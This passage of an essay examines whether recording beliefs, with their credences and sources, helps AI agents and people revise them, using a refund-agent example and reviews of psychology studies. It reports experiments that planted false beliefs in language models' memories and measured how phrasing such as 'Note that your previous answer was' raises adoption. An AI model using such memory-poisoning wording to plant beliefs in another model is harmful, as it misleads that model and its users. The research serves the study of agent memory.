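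To reconcile the two judgments, the agent needs to know what evidence each is based on. Suppose its record contains only "annual plan, 0.96". The agent rereads the January note and the customer's message, reaches 0.96 again, and treats the recorded figure as further support. Together, the note and message multiply the odds by 18, so counting them twice raises the credence to 0.998. If the agent counts them a third time, even the downgrade entry, which divides the odds by 200, lowers the credence only to 0.98, and the agent pays. If the record listed its sources, the agent could see that it had already counted them.

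This is a good reason to keep evidence and not just conclusions. The experiments by Wang and colleagues also support this, but they measured task success, not whether agents changed their minds when they should have. Full records don't guarantee that an agent will do so, because they also preserve whatever it did while following a bad lesson. An investigator will still want to know what the agent believed on 14 May, so the company could keep conclusions for audits and leave them out of the agent's searches, though this arrangement is untested.

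BeliefMem provides some direct support for keeping rival explanations, because it corrected planted false beliefs better than a memory of single conclusions did. The experiments by Chen and colleagues support this indirectly, since correct answers remained available in stores that were almost entirely false. If the refund agent's memory showed "annual plan" and "may have downgraded since" side by side, the agent would have a reason to open the billing system, though we can only guess whether it would.

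The wording of old entries is easier to change. Wang and Koch tested the phrase "Note that your previous answer was" with and without "Note that" and "your", on 20 dilemmas and four models. Across the models, removing "your" clearly reduced adoption of the planted view, while removing "Note that" had no clear effect. These are the results for the two models that responded to the wording:

| Wording | GPT-4o | Qwen-3.7-Max |
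|---|---|---|
| With both | 80.6% | 32.5% |
| With "your" only | 24.2% | 35.8% |
| With neither | 10.8% | 10.0% |

The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, so changing it may be unnecessary for some newer models. The experiments also didn't test whether changing the wording helps an agent that has formed a wrong belief itself. The company should still show where an entry came from. It could write "8 January, plan: annual, source: summary of a chat" without mentioning "your belief". Attributing the entry to another model, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their experiment, would make its provenance false.

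The agent can also check a belief against an outside source before acting on it or repeating it. Chen and colleagues directly tested the timing of such checks, though in an artificial store about a single fact. The refund agent would open the billing system when it first writes "annual plan", and again before it pays.

None of these experiments compared how readily the same agent revised its beliefs with and without a full belief record, one that includes credences, reasons and sources. *The Memory Trap* came closest by running models with and without their own notes, but those notes contained no credences or grounds. Kumaran and colleagues showed their models a bare answer.

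The refund company could run the missing trial with its test customers. It would give the same agent the same downgrade entry under three conditions: with no record, with only its old conclusion, and with a full belief record. It would then divide the size of each revision by the size of the ideal one. The trial should also include customers whose old note is correct and whose objection is weak. Otherwise, an agent that dropped every belief as soon as someone objected would look perfectly open-minded.

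## Does writing beliefs down make people more open to changing them?

Researchers can control whether a person writes down her first answer, when she writes it, and who will read it, though they can't hide it from her as they can with a language model. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1950s. In some, writing made people less likely to change their minds, and in others it made them think more openly. The results differed largely because the experiments asked people to write different things for different readers.

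### Writing down an answer before hearing other people's

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) asked 101 students at New York University which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The task was easy, and people who did it alone in similar experiments made fewer than one error on average. In this study, each student also learned what other people had answered, and in 24 of the 36 rounds those answers were unanimous and clearly wrong. In one version, the students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons to answer, and the researchers controlled the lights that showed the other people's supposed answers.

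Some of these students wrote down their own answer before they saw the others':

| What the student did first | Average number of wrong answers copied from the group |
|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased the answer after each round | 3.90 |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet, to be thrown away later | 1.37 |
| Wrote on a signed sheet, to be handed in | 1.38 |

Writing their answers on paper reduced the errors students copied from others by about three quarters, and signing the paper made no further difference. In a second version, where students sat facing the others and spoke their answers aloud, those who signed copied slightly more errors (2.52) than those who kept an unsigned sheet (1.67). Students who wrote nothing copied 7.08.

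Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the unsigned sheet felt public too, because someone might still see it. The erasable pad was clearly private and had a smaller effect. They thought it helped partly by keeping students from misremembering their first judgment, as people do with old opinions. But students with a sheet could also see all their earlier answers in the series, while students with a pad could see only the latest one. The longer record may have strengthened the sheet group's resolve, whether or not they imagined a reader. With only 11 to 13 students in each group, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

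The students who stuck to their answers in this experiment were nearly always right to do so, although people often cite the result as evidence that commitment makes people stubborn. The group never corrected a mistake that a student was likely to have made, so the experiment can't show whether writing an answer down protects good judgments in particular or any judgment at all.

The researchers also offered theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Students in these groups, who wrote nothing down, copied an average of 12.47 wrong answers, more than twice as many as students with no group to support. Many said they felt obliged to the others. Writing down a first answer might help most in such a team, but Deutsch and Gerard did not test the two together.

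### Explaining a belief whose evidence turns out to be false

People can also hold on to a belief after learning that the evidence for it was invalid. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, showed this in two experiments with 60 school students and 144 undergraduates, all female. They gave each participant a false score on an unfamiliar task, telling real suicide notes from fake ones, and then explained that they had fixed the score in advance. The participants accepted this, but those given high scores still rated their ability higher than those given low scores did. This resembles the case of Karen, who learned that her aptitude results belonged to someone else.

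This effect appeared without any written record, even in people who had only watched the task and the explanation. *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) tested whether writing makes it worse. The researchers gave 60 Stanford students two short case studies of firefighters, one successful and one not, with each man's answers to a test of his willingness to take risks. For half of the students, the successful firefighter was the one who took risks, and for the other half, he was the cautious one. Some students then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. Afterward, the researchers told most of the students that both cases were fictitious, then asked all of them what they personally believed about firefighters in general.

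One question asked what percentage of risky choices successful and unsuccessful firefighters would make on new test items. These are the average differences between the two percentages, so a positive number means that the students expected successful firefighters to take more risks:

| | Had read that risk-takers succeed | Had read that cautious men succeed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not told that the cases were fictitious | +42.1 | −38.5 | 80.6 |
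| Told, without having written an explanation | +26.1 | −9.9 | 36.0 |
| Told, after writing an explanation | +37.1 | −30.5 | 67.6 |

The gap would have closed if the students had returned to their earlier beliefs. Instead, 45 percent of it remained among students who had not written an explanation, compared with 84 percent among those who had. Writing an explanation also made the belief more likely to persist on the other two measures, although the difference on one of them could easily have been due to chance. Each group had ten students.

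Some of them may have kept their belief for a sensible reason. Firefighting takes courage, and that is true even though the case studies were fictitious. But students who had read the opposite cases noticed just as readily that a reckless firefighter endangers himself. Since people could find a convincing reason for whichever conclusion they had been given, the reasons were weak evidence for either. One student who had read about the successful risk-taker warned the researchers that their experiment would fail because nobody could ever believe the opposite.

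The experiment also had no group that wrote an explanation and then kept believing that the cases were real, so it is unclear whether writing protected the belief from the correction or strengthened it before the correction came.

The content of the explanation may also matter. In a first experiment with 70 students, Anderson and colleagues noticed that some had written about a general cause, such as the risks a firefighter has to take to save people, while others had only restated which man made which choices. The belief survived better among students who gave a general cause. In the experiment with 60 students, this pattern was too weak to be statistically significant.

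If the pattern is real, it matters whether a belief record gives a theory or an observation as the reason for a belief. The refund manager might write on 8 July, "Mistakes will stay low, because an agent that has to look things up becomes careful." That theory would still sound plausible if she later learned that the accounts department had miscounted. If she instead writes, "One mistake in the first week, by the accounts department's count," she can see at once that the miscount removes her reason.

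Writing an argument seems to shift people's views toward it, even when they initially disagree with it. Vaidis et al. (2024) asked almost 4,900 people in 39 laboratories to write either an essay against their own view or a neutral one. Those who wrote against their own view ended up closer to the position they had defended. Classical dissonance theory predicts that this happens mainly when people feel free to refuse, but there was no significant difference between those who had been given a choice and those who had not. The effect is therefore better established than its cause. Someone worried about their own bias could try writing the case for the other side, but a shift in their view could come from the writing itself and would not show that the other side was right.

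Explaining to people how false impressions survive a correction can also help. When Ross et al. did this, as well as telling people their scores were fake, most of the mistaken self-assessments disappeared. A plain warning did almost nothing against hindsight bias, so the more specific explanation may have mattered.

### Having to justify a view to someone

Recording a belief for yourself differs from recording one you have to defend to others. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested this difference with 325 people, who wrote down their thoughts on capital punishment, university tuition and two other political issues. Half wrote before rating their position on each issue, and half wrote afterwards. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their views to another participant, whom the researchers described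 as liberal, described as conservative, or did not describe.

The researchers then scored how complex the thoughts were, from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that killing is always wrong would score 1, while someone who also worried that some crimes seem to demand the death penalty would score about 3. Higher scores required explaining how such considerations fit together.

| Whom the writer expected to face | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
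|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Taking a position in private did not make people's later thoughts any simpler. Their thoughts became more one-sided only when they also expected to defend that position. People who had not yet taken a position and expected to face someone with unknown views considered the most sides. Even they averaged only 2.05, so most of them were not thinking very hard about the death penalty.

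The chance to think first made people more flexible, but some who knew the listener's views shifted towards them. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal gave more liberal ratings than the anonymous group (5.49 against 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 7), and those expecting a conservative gave more conservative ones (4.37). People who had to rate their position straight away barely adjusted it to the listener.

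This experiment measured how people thought about issues, without giving them new evidence. In an earlier experiment, published in 1983, Tetlock had people judge a defendant's guilt from evidence presented in different orders. They normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict largely avoided this, but telling people afterwards did not help, because they had already interpreted the later evidence in light of their first impression.

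An impression can have this effect without any public commitment. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes experiments in which Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo gave 126 students a mock civil case and 122 a mock criminal one. Although all of them first watched a court video in which jurors were asked not to form hasty opinions, their tentative leanings affected how they viewed each new piece of evidence. Someone who avoids writing down her view to keep an open mind may therefore still have a leaning, with no record of when it began.

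Having to answer for a decision already made can lead people to defend it even when it is failing. Tetlock and colleagues cite a 1979 experiment by Frederick Fox and Barry Staw, in which people playing managers had to decide whether to put more money into a failing policy. They were most likely to invest more when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock describes this kind of defence as the point "where you really hunker down and raise the defenses."

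Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this field in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse. People are most likely to question their own thinking if they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. It also helps if they don't know the audience's views but believe that it wants accuracy, is well informed and has a legitimate reason to ask, and if the audience will judge how they reached their decision, not just the outcome. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the benefits of judging the process but also points out what that research overlooks. For example, an employee can follow every step of an approved process and still get poor results.

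These findings suggest that the worst time for the refund manager to show colleagues her forecast is just after she has settled on it, if they are likely to see a change as weakness. She would do better to know from the start that someone will ask how she reached each figure, without knowing what that person hopes to hear. Most of the experiments behind this advice lasted a single session, so they don't show how having to explain revisions every week for a year affects someone.

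### Forecasts that someone will score

A forecasting tournament makes people accountable in a different way, by asking them for the probabilities of events and scoring their answers once the outcomes are known. The organisers don't care which side forecasters are on, and forecasters gain nothing by defending a bad forecast.

Numbers also make a bad forecast harder to defend. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that "might happen" could mean a probability of 0.1 or 0.9, so a pundit who uses such words can always claim to have been right. Even after a clear failure, people tend to argue that the event almost happened or that it will still happen eventually. A forecast of 0.85 that something will happen by the end of July leaves little room for these excuses, though the forecaster can still blame bad luck.

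Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes asked whether taking part in such a tournament also changes people's political views. *Why good forecasters become better people* (Harford, 2018) reports that they randomly assigned volunteers either to forecast or to a control group that did not. One forecasting question was whether President Trump would announce US withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in his first 100 days. By the end, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies and were less likely to think of the other side as extremists.

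Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of forecasters with everyone else. However, Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Tetlock co-founded, describes the result as a difference between people who "actively engaged" in the two-year tournament and people who did not forecast. If volunteers with extreme views were more likely to lose interest, the remaining forecasters would look moderate even if none of them had changed their minds. The seriousness of this problem depends on how many volunteers dropped out and whether the analysis included them.

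It is also unclear which part of the tournament had the effect. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) emphasises that participants turn their beliefs into probabilities and track their accuracy. But forecasters also read a lot of news and have to imagine how the less likely outcome could happen. Harford compares this with studies in which people had to explain how a policy such as the Affordable Care Act works, found that they couldn't, and became more moderate. A later project, funded by the John Templeton Foundation, set out to separate the effects of accountability, feedback and contact with opponents' views.

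The explanations in those policy studies had the opposite effect to the ones the Stanford students wrote about firefighters, but the tasks were different. Describing step by step how an insurance mandate lowers premiums is much harder than thinking of a reason why brave people make good firefighters. An explanation may make people humbler only when it is difficult enough to expose what they don't know.

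### Comparing new evidence with one's own view

Someone who keeps a belief record will sometimes compare new evidence with an old entry. O'Leary and Fletcher (2024), in *Thinking about Believing*, tested a simple version of this with 155 psychology students. The students rated from 1 to 6 whether scientists should be able to modify human DNA to control physical traits and the risk of disease, then read a short passage arguing against their view. Half answered written questions about how the passage compared with their beliefs and how convincing it was. The other half answered questions about its grammar and composition. All the students then rated the statement again.

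| | Compared the passage with their beliefs | Commented on its grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement towards the passage | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Moved towards the passage | 43% | 35% |
| Did not move | 52% | 62% |
| Moved away from it | 5% | 4% |

Both groups changed their ratings, and students who compared the passage with their beliefs changed theirs by 0.35 points more, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = .055). The reported averages and spreads imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.02 to 0.72, so the data are consistent with both no effect and one large enough to double the change. The students who made the comparison also wrote more, but writing more was not associated with a larger change in ratings.

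No group read the passage without writing, so the experiment can't show whether writing about evidence helps in general. Some of the change in ratings may not have been persuasion. All the students started on one side of the scale and had more room to move towards the passage than away from it, so random changes in their answers would have looked like a response to it. The students also gave their second rating immediately, and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

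A newer trial used a longer conversation with an AI system to encourage reflection. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) randomly assigned 400 people to talk with a language model either about intellectual humility, which is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, or about something unrelated for the same length of time. The model explained the idea, asked people to apply it to situations, and then questioned their reasoning as they came up with situations of their own.

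People in the humility conversation rated themselves 0.26 points higher afterwards on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.07 points in the control group. The difference of 0.19 was the same two weeks later. In the humility group, 14.5 percent of people improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 4.5 percent of the control group. The effect lasted longer than those of most short exercises of this kind, which Mahjabin and Baten describe as typically temporary or limited to one topic.

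But participants rated their own humility, and the researchers did not test whether they would revise a belief when given evidence against it. People who have just learned in a conversation why humility is a virtue may rate themselves as more humble. The model also didn't show people what they used to think. A tool that showed users dated records of their own opinions and reasons would be a different intervention, and it could just as easily make them defensive.

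### Which differences matter?

The experiments differ in so many ways at once that it is hard to say which features of a record make people more open:

| Study | What people wrote | Who would see it | When they wrote | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsch and Gerard | Conclusions | Nobody, or the experimenter | Before hearing others | Errors copied from the group |
| Anderson and colleagues | Reasons | The researchers | Before learning that the evidence was fictitious | How much of the belief remained |
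| Tetlock and colleagues | Thoughts and positions | Anonymous researchers, or also a discussion partner | Before or after taking a position | Complexity of the thoughts |
| Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes | Probabilities, later scored | The organisers | Throughout the tournament | Moderation of political views |
| O'Leary and Fletcher | Comparisons with their own view, or comments on grammar | The researchers | After reading a counterargument | Change in one rating |

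The best evidence concerns timing. In one experiment, Tetlock and colleagues found that expecting to justify their views affected people in opposite ways before and after they took a position. The evidence on privacy is mixed. Taking a position privately did not narrow people's thinking in that experiment, but Deutsch and Gerard's students held on to their answers more firmly after writing them down, even on a pad that nobody else would see. Perhaps people stand by a judgment about a line more firmly than an opinion about tuition because it feels more like a fact.

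None of these studies compared a conclusion alone with a conclusion and its sources. Anderson and colleagues compared an explanation with no explanation, and the explanation was mostly a theory the students made up on the spot. None compared scored with unscored forecasts either, because the tournament's control group made no forecasts. The case for scoring therefore rests mainly on the argument that a score makes excuses harder.

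### Changing one's mind more often, or being right more often

Most of these experiments measured whether people changed their views, thought of more considerations or became more moderate, none of which shows that they became more accurate. O'Leary and Fletcher's students moved towards whichever passage they read, so supporters of gene editing became less keen while opponents warmed to it. They can't all have moved towards the right answer, if there is one. A moderate political view isn't necessarily more accurate than an extreme one, either. Lerner and Tetlock warn that more careful thought does not always improve a judgment, because people who expect to justify themselves sometimes give weight to irrelevant details.

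Whether it is good for a written answer to make someone harder to move depends on who is trying to move her. Suppose that the refund manager answers a series of yes-or-no questions and that her first judgment is right 80 percent of the time. When a colleague disagrees, she gives in half the time, regardless of how sure she is. Suppose also that writing her answer first cuts this by three quarters, as the sheet of paper did for the students judging lines, so that she gives in one time in eight:

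| How often the colleague is right | Her accuracy without writing | Her accuracy with writing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 85% | 81% |

The written answer makes her change her mind less often, both when her colleague is unreliable and when he knows better than she does. She becomes more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. To become more accurate in both, she would have to accept good advice more often than bad, which requires knowing what each opinion is based on. A record of sources could help her with that in a way that a record of conclusions could not.

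Forecasting tournaments are the best place to look for effects on accuracy, because every question has an answer. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* reports that people with a more open-minded style of thinking made more accurate forecasts. Revising often does not guarantee accuracy, since the volunteers Augenblick and Rabin studied tended to revise too much. Training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent each year compared with untrained forecasters. It taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to combine several predictions, and to watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. The untrained forecasters also recorded their probabilities, so the improvement came from learning how to revise them, not from recording them.
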